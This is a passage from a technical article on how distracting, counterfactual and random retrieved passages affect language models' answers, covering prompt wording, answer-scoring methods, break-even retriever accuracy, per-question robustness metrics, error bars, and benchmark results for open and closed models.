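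Zhou and colleagues tested this directly, though with counterfactual passages instead of distracting ones. They gave fifteen systems the same questions and passages under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth" even if they appeared mistaken, and the soft one was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". On trivia questions that the models had answered correctly without passages, GPT-5.6 switched to the false answer about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 16% and 6% of the time. Averaged over all fifteen systems, the gap between the two instructions ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets.

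They then reworded both instructions twice and repeated the test on two models. The gap stayed between 10.8 and 11.6 points for one model and between 7.8 and 9.3 for the other. The gap therefore depends mainly on which source the instruction favours, and much less on the exact wording.

The soft instruction barely reduced accuracy when the passages were correct. The seven commercial models averaged about 90% on the trivia questions under both prompts. But these models already know most trivia answers, so favouring their own knowledge does little harm. With a company's internal documents, the same instruction could lead a model to override correct passages with a wrong guess.

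G can also change when the prompt lets the model abstain. Mazuryk and colleagues compared a prompt that told the model to extract the answer from the documents with one that asked for a short answer and allowed "Unsure about answer". Given only the gold passage, all five models did worse with the second prompt, by 3 points (Mistral) to 11 points (Qwen2.5). They suggest that models allowed to abstain do so even when the answer is present. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the permission may not account for the whole gap.

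A tester can also put the model's own knowledge into the prompt by having it draft an answer without retrieval and including that draft with the passages. When Cao and colleagues did this, models became modestly more robust, probably because they could rely on the draft. But they also used the passages less, which sometimes lowered their overall performance. The method adds no relevance judgement, so it remains implicit, but it requires a second call to the model.

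### The dispute over unrelated passages

Prompt design also explains much of a puzzling result from 2024, when Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random Wikipedia passages to the input could improve answers. With a gold passage next to the question, one random passage lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56% to 49%, but fourteen raised it to 59%. MPT's accuracy rose from 21% to 29% with a few random passages.

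The best-known figure, a 35% improvement, is a relative gain measured with search results, not gold passages. Accuracy with four retrieved passages rose from 19% to 25% when the researchers added fifteen random passages. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, which can make its output degenerate.

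Other early evidence was mixed. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* reported that word strings that do not form sentences improved accuracy by 3.32% on average for Llama-3-8B and 1.65% for Qwen2-7B. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) found instead that adding passages from any level of similarity to the question made Mistral's answers less correct. Yoran and colleagues had already found that replacing useful passages with random ones lowered their model's score by more than ten points on average. Cuconasu and colleagues added random passages to useful ones, and a model could easily lose accuracy in the first situation and gain it in the second.

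Mazuryk and colleagues traced the gain largely to the original test. Its prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents lacked one, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Under these rules, Llama-3-8B scored 15% with the gold passage alone and 69% with twelve random passages added. With the gold passage alone, about 74% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by a reminder to extract five tokens. Adding random passages made these failures less common.

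They then used the chat format that the models were trained on, allowed 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" option.

| Model | Gold passage only | Gold and 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Every model now did slightly worse with the random passages. But Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from them with the prompt that allowed "Unsure about answer". Mazuryk and colleagues also ruled out compression as the cause of the gain. The original study had compressed its models to save memory, but the gain persisted when Mazuryk's team ran the same models at higher precision.

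They tested their new prompts only on contexts that include a gold passage. They repeated the experiment behind the 35% figure only under the original rules, so their results don't directly refute that figure. But the figure came from the same restrictive prompt and 15-token limit, so it is a poor reason to add random text to a working system.

Unrelated passages are still useful as a control. A tester can replace each distracting passage with an unrelated one of the same length. If the score falls just as far, the model is reacting to the presence of extra text. If it falls much less, the on-topic content is misleading the model.

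## Scoring the answers

How much a score falls when the passages get worse, if it falls at all, depends partly on how the tester marks the answers and whether they compare averages or individual questions. A test with a few hundred questions can also show a gap of several points by chance alone.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Most question sets come with reference answers, which their makers accept as correct. Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. Word recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer as input, and outputs whether the two answers agree.

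AmbigQA, one of the question sets Shen and colleagues used, is a version of Natural Questions reworked to remove ambiguity. One of its questions is when the first *Star Wars* film came out in fewer than 32 cinemas, and the reference answer is May 25, 1977.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Word recall | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May 25, 1977" | 100 | 100 | Right |
| "It opened on May 25, 1977, in a few cinemas" | 0 | 100 | Right |
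| "May 25, 1983" | 0 | 67 | Wrong |
| "Not on May 25, 1977" | 0 | 100 | Wrong |
| "1977" | 0 | 33 | Depends on whether the year is enough |

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects most of the right ones. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023), people marked 1,200 answers from four models. Exact match accepted 22% of the 961 answers they judged correct and one of the 239 they judged wrong. Many of the correct answers it rejected were simply longer than the reference. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) also attributes most failures of exact match to differences in form.

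The strictness of exact match affects some models more than others. In tests by Adlakha and colleagues on Natural Questions, a small model trained on that question set scored 46.6 by exact match, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.6. By word recall, Llama-2-7B scored higher, with 59.3 to the small model's 54.5. Using exact match to compare a model before and after fine-tuning may mostly measure whether the model has learned to write short answers.

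Shen and colleagues chose word recall because it does not penalise long answers. They also marked 100 cases from each question set by hand and found that word recall matched their marks best. When a question has several reference answers, they take the highest score. They report the average on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were right.

Partial credit causes a problem in tests of robustness, because distracting passages tend to produce near misses. *Return of the Jedi*, a later film in the series, opened on May 25, 1983. A model that takes this date from a distracting passage still earns two thirds of the credit, which raises D and makes the model look more robust than it is. An answer that names both the right person and the wrong one earns full credit. Word recall can also be too harsh. For a question in SciQ, a set of school science questions,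 the reference answer is "exothermic process", so a model that answers "exothermic" gets half credit.

A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, and *CLEV* (2025) found that single model judges agreed with people's marks better than exact match did. But a poor judge can badly distort a comparison. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared ways of marking five systems on Natural Questions. People ranked GPT-4 first, with 80.3% correct, and Bing Chat second, with 78.2%. GPT-3.5 as the judge ranked Bing Chat last, with 54.1%, while string matching ranked it first.

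Cao and colleagues check for a string match and then take the majority vote of three judges from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Over 610,500 answers, pairs of judges agreed 91.8% of the time on average, close to the 92.4% agreement between two people in the tests by Adlakha and colleagues. If the judges' errors were independent and equally common, each judge would be wrong about 4% of the time. But agreement can't reveal errors that all three judges share.

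One such error comes from the judge's own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade answers against the replacements. On SciQ, with a random replacement of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's fell to 49.3% without reasoning but only to 85.2% with it. Judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

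This rarely matters when the reference answers are true and well known, but it matters a great deal when the model is supposed to answer only from the passages and a passage contradicts common knowledge, for example by stating an unusual company policy or a counterfactual. A tester can then swap a few dozen references and check that the judge follows them.

Long answers are harder to score by any method. For WixQA, a set of customer-support questions, Cao and colleagues mainly scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's two-word sequences that it contained. On 50 questions they also split each reference answer into separate facts and asked three judges which facts the model's answer covered. The two methods' rankings of the models agreed only moderately on two of the three robustness metrics, so small differences between models on long answers are not very reliable.

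For short answers, it makes sense to use a strong judge and have people mark a sample of answers from each condition. Subtracting D from N mostly cancels errors that affect all conditions equally, but not errors that are more common with distracting passages.

### Break-even retriever accuracy

The average scores with no context ($N$), gold passages ($G$) and distracting passages ($D$) can also show whether retrieval is worthwhile on average. That depends on how often a good search raises the score by $G - N$ and how often a bad one lowers it by $N - D$.

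Suppose the retriever finds a gold passage for a share $r$ of the questions and returns only distracting passages for the rest. The average score with retrieval is then $rG + (1-r)D$. Setting this equal to the score without context gives

$$rG + (1-r)D = N$$

$$r(G - D) = N - D$$

$$r^* = \frac{N - D}{G - D}$$

The result, $r^*$, is the break-even retriever accuracy. Retrieval raises the average score only if the retriever finds a gold passage more often than that.

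On AmbigQA, GPT-4 scored 71.07 with no context, 89.98 with gold passages and 52.50 with distracting ones in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Its break-even accuracy is therefore

$$r^* = \frac{71.07 - 52.50}{89.98 - 52.50} = \frac{18.57}{37.48} \approx 0.50$$

GPT-4 gained about as much from a gold passage as it lost from a distracting one, so the retriever had to succeed on about half of the questions for retrieval to break even. If the retriever succeeds on 75%, the formula predicts a score of 80.6, which is 9.5 points better than no retrieval. If it succeeds on 30%, which is how often BM25's top passage contained the answer string in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, the formula predicts 63.7, which is 7.3 points worse.

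If D is as high as N, the break-even accuracy is zero, and any retriever that sometimes succeeds will help. If G is no higher than N, no retriever helps. The formula also assumes that a successful search returns only gold passages. If it returns other passages too, a tester can replace G with the score for a mixed context, which usually raises the break-even accuracy.

### When the retriever fails on the hard questions

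The formula also assumes that the retriever's success doesn't depend on how difficult the question is for the model. In an invented case with scores close to GPT-4's, half of the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | N | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90 | 95 | 70 |
| Hard half | 50 | 85 | 35 |
| All | 70 | 90 | 52.5 |

The break-even accuracy is 0.47, so a retriever that succeeds on half of the questions should help slightly, raising the score from 70 to 71.25. But if it succeeds only on the easy half, the score is the average of 95 and 35, which is 65. If it succeeds only on the hard half, the score is the average of 85 and 70, which is 77.5. The same retriever accuracy can lower the score by 5 points or raise it by 7.5.

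The more harmful pattern, in which retrievers lose passages mostly on questions that the model finds hard, is probably closer to reality. *RAGFlip* (2026) offers some evidence for it on HotpotQA. It replaced BM25 with each of three other retrievers and examined the questions for which BM25 had found a relevant passage but the new retriever had not. The model had already answered 78–84% of these questions wrongly with BM25's passages. Because the model had passages when it was tested, this result doesn't show how many of the questions it could answer from its own knowledge.

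A tester who can run the real retriever does not need the assumption. Let $S$ stand for the questions on which the retriever succeeds and $F$ for those on which it fails. Retrieval raises the average when

$$r\,(G_S - N_S) > (1 - r)\,(N_F - D_F)$$

so that the total gain on the successes exceeds the total loss on the failures. In the invented case with the easy half retrieved, the gain is 5 points on half of the questions and the loss is 15 points on the other half.

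### Averages hide lost answers

A higher average can conceal real harm. Suppose a model answers ten questions, first without context and then with it.

| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| Right without context | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong without context | 3 | 1 |

The model answers six of ten questions correctly without retrieval and seven with it, so its average rises by 10 points. But with retrieval it gets two of the original six, or a third, wrong. The no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it, is 80%.

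*Return or Revise?* (2026) uses paired measures of this kind for answers that a model revises after reading retrieved text. The harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, here two of six. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, here three of four. A method that always kept the better of the two answers would get nine of the ten questions right, two more than using retrieval every time. No method of choosing between the answers could add more than that, so the gap is useful to know before building one.

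A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) enlarged the collection that a system searched and kept everything else fixed. On 400 questions from Natural Questions, exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but on 40 of them the model consistently gave one answer with the small collection and consistently gave a different one with the large collection.

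### Three per-question metrics

Cao and colleagues based three metrics on the comparison of individual questions. They tested models with six passage counts and three passage orders. Let $f(q,k,o)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, of the model's answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, and let $f(q,0)$ be its score without retrieval. $Q$, $K$ and $O$ are the sets of questions, passage counts and orders, and vertical bars give the size of a set. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

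The no-degradation rate (NDR) is

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{1}{|Q||K||O|}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\sum_{o} \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\big]$$

In words, it is the share of all combinations of question, passage count and order in which retrieval did not make the answer worse.

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) measures whether adding passages ever makes an answer worse. With the passage counts in increasing order, $k_1 < k_2 < \dots$, it is

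$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{1}{|Q||O|(|K|-1)}\sum_{q}\sum_{o}\sum_{i=2}^{|K|} \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o) \ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all } j < i\big]$$

This metric measures how often the answer with a given number of passages is at least as good as every answer with fewer. It is strict, since a model that answers correctly with the smallest number of passages and wrongly with the other five scores 0 on that question, while a model that is wrong all six times scores 1. Cao and colleagues also tried a softer version that follows the overall trend and tolerates a single dip. This raised the scores but did not change the ranking of the models.

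Retrieval order robustness (ROR) measures how much the order of the passages matters:

$$\mathrm{ROR} = \frac{1}{|Q||K|}\sum_{q}\sum_{k} \big(1 - 2\,\sigma_{o}[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores across the orders. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so doubling it keeps the result between 0 and 1. With right-or-wrong marks and three orders, a case scores 1 if all three orders give the same mark and about 0.06 if one differs.

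A model that is always wrong gets a perfect score on all three. Cao and colleagues therefore also report a combined figure, performance-weighted robustness, which multiplies the geometric mean of the three metrics by the model's average score with retrieval:

$$\mathrm{PWR} = (\mathrm{NDR}\cdot\mathrm{RSR}\cdot\mathrm{ROR})^{1/3} \times \text{average score}$$

A single score combining accuracy and steadiness is convenient for ranking models, but a fairly accurate, erratic model can get the same score as a less accurate, steady one. Someone choosing a model for a particular use needs the separate numbers.

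### Why a model that knows more has more to lose

When answers are marked right or wrong, retrieval can make an answer worse only if the model would have got it right without retrieval. The no-degradation rate therefore can't fall below the share of questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval. A model that gets 10 of 100 questions right without retrieval, and gets all 10 wrong with it, has a no-degradation rate of 90%. A model that gets 90 right without retrieval, and gets 10 of those wrong with it, has the same rate, although it keeps 80 right answers and the first model keeps none.

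The drop from N to D has the same problem. GPT-4 could lose up to 71 points on AmbigQA, while a model that starts at 15 can lose at most 15, so a larger drop for a stronger model does not by itself show that it is more easily misled. Dividing the drop by N helps, and by that measure GPT-4 lost 26% (18.57 of its 71.07 points). But this is a net figure, since a few distracting passages prompt right answers that offset some of the losses. The harm rate counts only the losses, so it is better for comparing models on the questions they all know.

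### How much of a gap is chance

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions that the tester could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For right-or-wrong marks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. Shen and colleagues tested each model on 200 questions per set. At a score of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 43% to 57%. Word recall gives partial credit, which makes the true error somewhat smaller.

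The gap between two scores includes the sampling error of both. If two models each score near 50% on separate samples of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap is 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. GPT-4's 18.57-point loss on AmbigQA is well above that. Its break-even accuracy of 0.50 is less certain. If the errors in N, G and D were independent, the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but it is probably narrower because the three scores come from the same questions.

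Using the same questions helps because some questions are easy in every condition and others are hard in every condition. When a tester subtracts one score from the other question by question, that shared difficulty drops out. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

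where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose a model's score on 200 questions rises from 60% to 70%. Treated as two separate samples, the rise has a standard error of 4.7 points. If 30 questions went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the paired error is only 3.1. If 60 improved and 40 got worse, as in the ten-question example scaled up, it is 4.9, and pairing brings no extra precision. It still reveals the 40 lost answers.

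Even paired tests need many questions to detect small effects. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, under plausible assumptions about difficulty and with no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions and one randomly varying answer to each, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 13.2 points. Asking each question ten times reduces it to 7.5 points. Tests with about 200 questions per set can therefore detect large effects, such as the gain from a gold passage, but not most of the small differences between similar models.

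Repeated answers also matter for the per-question metrics, because a model's answer can change when nothing else does. Ning and Li asked every question twice with each collection. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so about half of the new collection's apparent effect was ordinary variation. Cao and colleagues ran each model only once in each set-up, always choosing the most probable next token, and note that commercial models still vary under that setting. Their no-degradation rates therefore probably count some losses that retrieval did not cause. To correct for this, a tester can ask each question twice without passages and measure how often a right answer turns wrong the second time.

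The eighteen combinations of passage count and order for a single question are not independent tests, and neither are several questions from one conversation. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, or whole conversations, thousands of times and see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, handles repeated answers to the same question. According to its paper, most published evaluations still give no error bar.

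## Results with one kind of passage at a time, in open and closed models

Shen and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 with no context, with gold passages and with distracting passages. Five were open models, whose weights anyone can download: Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. The other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were closed models, which OpenAI offered only as a service. The results in this section come from prompting the models before any fine-tuning for the task.

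They warn that their results comparing open and closed models might not hold for newer ones, and later tests suggest that the results have partly reversed. The older results are still useful because they show gains and losses side by side on five quite different sets of questions.

| Set | Kind of question | Example | Source of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | General knowledge | When did the first *Star Wars* film open in fewer than 32 cinemas? | Wikipedia |
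| ePQA | One Amazon product | How much do these weigh? | Product data |
| MuSiQue | Several facts combined | Who was the father of the White Rabbit's creator? | Wikipedia |
| SciQ | School science | What do you call a change that releases heat? | Textbooks |
| TopiOCQA | Conversation | Which club is associated with it? | Wikipedia |

In the last example, "it" refers to the guinea pig, which the model can tell only from the earlier turns of the conversation. Many of the ePQA passages are raw data, with labels and units nested inside one another. Each test set has 200 questions, so chance could easily explain a gap of a few points.

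### What the 2023 models gained and lost

The table gives word-recall scores for some of the more informative cases. The gain is G minus N, and the loss is N minus D.

| Set | Model | N | G | D | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Vicuna-33B | 57.6 | 74.8 | 53.3 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 57.7 | 85.3 | 41.9 | 27.6 | 15.8 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 71.1 | 90.0 | 52.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
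| MuSiQue | Vicuna-33B | 19.8 | 43.7 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 7.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 16.7 | 51.9 | 5.5 |
| SciQ | Vicuna-33B | 61.9 | 64.8 | 54.1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| SciQ | GPT-4 | 71.0 | 90.3 | 61.5 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| TopiOCQA | Vicuna-7B | 29.9 | 26.9 | 19.8 | −3.0 | 10.2 |
| TopiOCQA | GPT-4 | 57.4 | 76.4 | 55.7 | 19.1 | 1.7 |

The closed models used gold passages much better than the open models did. Averaged over the five sets, GPT-4 scored 81.7 with gold passages and GPT-3.5 73.6, while the open models scored between 50.3 and 59.3. The best open model came within seven points of GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA and SciQ but was 14 to 16 points behind on the other three sets. Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the raw data in ePQA and to the need to connect several passages or turns in the other two. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B got no benefit from gold passages on TopiOCQA, which contradicts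 their statement that every model improved greatly on every task.

All seven models did worse with distracting passages than with no context on all five datasets. The losses ranged from 0.3 points to GPT-4's 18.6 on AmbigQA.

Shen and colleagues also report that larger models resist distracting passages better, but the evidence is thin. Vicuna-33B lost 5.9 points on average, compared with 9.2 for the 7B version and 8.6 for the 13B version. But Llama-2-13B lost more than Llama-2-7B on every set except SciQ, where it lost 0.3 points and the 7B version lost 11.0. Both Llama models lost about 5.5 points on average.

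The researchers were most surprised by how much accuracy the closed models lost on common-knowledge questions. Models that score higher without context have more accuracy to lose, but this can't fully explain the result. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-33B scored almost the same on AmbigQA without context, yet GPT-3.5 lost 15.8 points and Vicuna-33B lost 4.3. GPT-4 led Vicuna-33B by more than 13 points without context, and distracting passages erased that lead. The pattern is weaker on SciQ, where GPT-4 lost only 1.7 points more than Vicuna-33B.

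One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relied more on whatever text they received, so good passages helped them more and bad ones hurt them more. That fits GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, where it also gained ten points more than Vicuna-33B. It doesn't fit GPT-4 on TopiOCQA, where it gained 19 points from gold passages and lost less than two to distracting ones, the smallest loss of the seven models.

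### Whether retrieval would have paid off

Break-even retriever accuracy puts the gains and losses together. On AmbigQA it was

$$r^*_{\text{GPT-3.5}} = \frac{57.69 - 41.93}{85.30 - 41.93} \approx 0.36 \qquad r^*_{\text{Vicuna-33B}} = \frac{57.59 - 53.25}{74.76 - 53.25} \approx 0.20$$

compared with 0.50 for GPT-4. A retriever that found a gold passage for 30% of the questions would therefore have helped Vicuna-33B and harmed the two closed models.

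A low break-even accuracy is not a reason to choose a model, though. If the retriever succeeded on half of the questions, GPT-4 would gain almost nothing from retrieval but would still score about 71, compared with about 64 each for Vicuna-33B and GPT-3.5.

A model with a small loss can still have a high break-even accuracy. On SciQ, Vicuna-33B lost fewer points from N to D than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but it also gained the least from gold passages, only 2.8 points. Its break-even accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for GPT-4.

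Shen and colleagues conclude that the loss from distracting passages is usually much smaller than the gain from gold ones, and that existing models are therefore good at ignoring distraction. "Usually" is fair, since the loss was less than half the gain in 24 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The loss was larger than the gain in five combinations, four of them on TopiOCQA. On AmbigQA, the dataset closest to ordinary search questions, GPT-4's loss and gain were nearly equal.

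The second half of the conclusion is harder to accept, since some losses were small only because the model knew little. GPT-4 lost 5.5 points on MuSiQue and 18.6 on AmbigQA, but both losses were about a quarter of its score without context, so the difference in points overstates the difference in robustness.

### A distracting passage beside a gold one

A context often contains both the answer and something misleading. Amiraz and colleagues tested seven open models on this case, using Natural Questions. They gave each model the gold passage alone, with a weak distracting passage (distracting effect below 0.2), and with a hard one (above 0.8). They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

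| Model | Gold only | Gold and weak | Gold and hard | Lost to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |

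One hard passage lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11 points, even though the answer was in the context each time. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, hardly better than Llama-3.1-8B, which has a ninth of the parameters.

The table probably understates the advantage of size, because the same passage can distract one model more than another. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, for example, is a hard distractor for the three smallest models but a weak one for Llama-3.3-70B. The large model lost about half as many points to hard passages as the smallest models did, and fewer passages are probably hard for it.

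Passages that share the gold passage's layout may be especially harmful to accuracy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that, in contexts of 300 records, accuracy fell when the distracting records had the same format as the gold one and gave plausible alternative answers. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is uncertain because 35.4% of the calls to it failed, and the failures may have occurred mostly on the hardest cases.

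### Closed models since GPT-4

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published N, G and D for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest repeat of the 2024 design is *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026), which tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four-option questions about the industry, headquarters, founding year and key people of 2,135 listed companies. The prompt told the models to use the context "if helpful".

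The passages were opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. For a question about Apple's industry, a distracting passage might describe Johnson & Johnson, whose industry was one of the wrong options. The counterfactual version was the same paragraph with Johnson & Johnson's name replaced by Apple's, so it described Apple as a pharmaceutical company in New Brunswick, New Jersey.

The table shows the harm rate on the industry questions. Havaldar and Santus grouped the companies' stock indices by how well each model did on them without context, and each range goes from the lowest to the highest harm rate among those groups.

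| Model | Distracting passage | Counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–4% | 53–67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0–9% | 68–84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0–4% | 66–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14–35% | 86–95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14–40% | 63–91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27–57% | 80–94% |

A passage about another company almost never made the three GPT-5 models lose a correct answer. In 2023, OpenAI's models lost more answers than the best open models on common-knowledge questions, but here they lost far fewer. The difference is no longer between open and closed models, though, because the closed Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly as the open Llama-3.1-70B. The GPT-5 models reason before they answer, which may explain some of their advantage, since the GPT models that Cao and colleagues tested were less robust without reasoning.

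These figures call for caution. A paragraph about Johnson & Johnson is much easier to dismiss than the top result of a failed search, so GPT-5 may do worse in practice. The results with correct passages are also odd. On the industry questions, the right company's paragraph barely raised any model's accuracy. On the founding-year questions, Havaldar and Santus kept only paragraphs that contained the right year, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored between 13% and 40%, where guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored as low as 21% in one group. A fault in the test seems more likely than Claude doing that badly with the answer in front of it, so its 64–80% harm rate on those questions with distracting passages deserves little weight.

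Counterfactual passages misled every model, including GPT-5, on more than half of the industry questions it had answered correctly. This may reflect the prompt more than the models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a single message told GPT-5.5 that it had previously given a certain answer, then showed it a document that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time. According to the paper, though, telling a closed model what it answered before is not enough to create a conflict between its own knowledge and the document. Gemini also followed such documents almost always, but the rate dropped to 11.8% when the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they varied their instructions. Newer closed models seem able to ignore a false passage, but only if they know that the user wants them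 to.

One test, *VELD-QA* (2026), does include GPT-6 Astra, though it has no condition without context. It contains questions about long documents, whose pages the models receive as images. When the three retrieved pages included every gold page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their scores with the gold pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points under the same conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Gemini models are a generation older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have closed with Gemini 4.

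When the search missed a gold page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 35 to 39 points lower than they did with the gold pages. We can't tell from that drop whether the remaining pages misled them, because a model is unlikely to remember a figure from a particular document, and without N we can't tell whether it lost an answer it knew or never knew the answer.

### True passages about the wrong year or place

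The evidence on open models is more detailed. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 959 multiple-choice questions to compare two kinds of misleading passage that support the same wrong answer. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the distracting passage correctly gives the figure for 2016, and the counterfactual passage wrongly gives that same figure for 2015. The gold passage gives the right figure for 2015.

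With reasoning switched off, one study tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly without context. One of the five options was "Insufficient information". With the distracting passage alone, the models kept the right answer on 56.8% of questions, switched to the passage's wrong answer on 29.3%, and abstained on 12.2%. With the counterfactual passage alone, they switched on 75.4%.

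The 29.3% depends heavily on one model, OLMo-2-13B, which took the wrong answer from 72.8% of the distracting passages. The other five did so from 16% to 26% of them. OLMo-2-13B responded to true statements about another year almost exactly as it did to false statements about the right year.

Among the three Qwen3 models, the largest was misled most often by both counterfactual and distracting passages. Counterfactual passages misled the 8B version 63.7% of the time, the 14B version 70.9% and the 32B version 85.4%. Distracting passages misled the 32B version 24.6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the other two. Part of this may come from the choice of questions, since the 32B model could answer more of them from memory and may have had lower confidence in some of the extra answers. Even so, the trend is the opposite of the one Shen and colleagues reported.

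Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the distracting passages as not applying, although each passage stated its year, place or subject. When a model did recognise the mismatch, it still chose the passage's wrong answer to the question 20.3% of the time. So being able to spot a mismatch isn't enough to stop a model from using the passage. Because the two requests were separate, though, this doesn't show that a model would ignore a verdict it had just written down.

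When the context also contained a gold passage, distracting passages misled the models only 0.9% of the time. The conditions were easier than in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues, where hard passages lowered scores by 6 to 11 points. Here the passages were single claims with an explicit date or place, and the models already knew the answers. The Natural Questions passages in their tests were full paragraphs, and the models could not have answered many of the questions unaided.

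Counterfactual passages still misled the models 21.0% of the time on average when they appeared beside a gold passage. The rate was 3.9% when the gold passage came first and 38.1% when the counterfactual one did. A search system that lists its results by rank can easily put the counterfactual passage first.

An instruction to use only applicable passages, and otherwise abstain, cut the errors from distracting passages from 29.3% to 15.1%. But right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on 77.9% of the questions. This is a large improvement if the target is to abstain, but a severe loss if the target is to fall back on the model's own knowledge. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the context contained only the gold passage.

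### Very small models and models without instruction training

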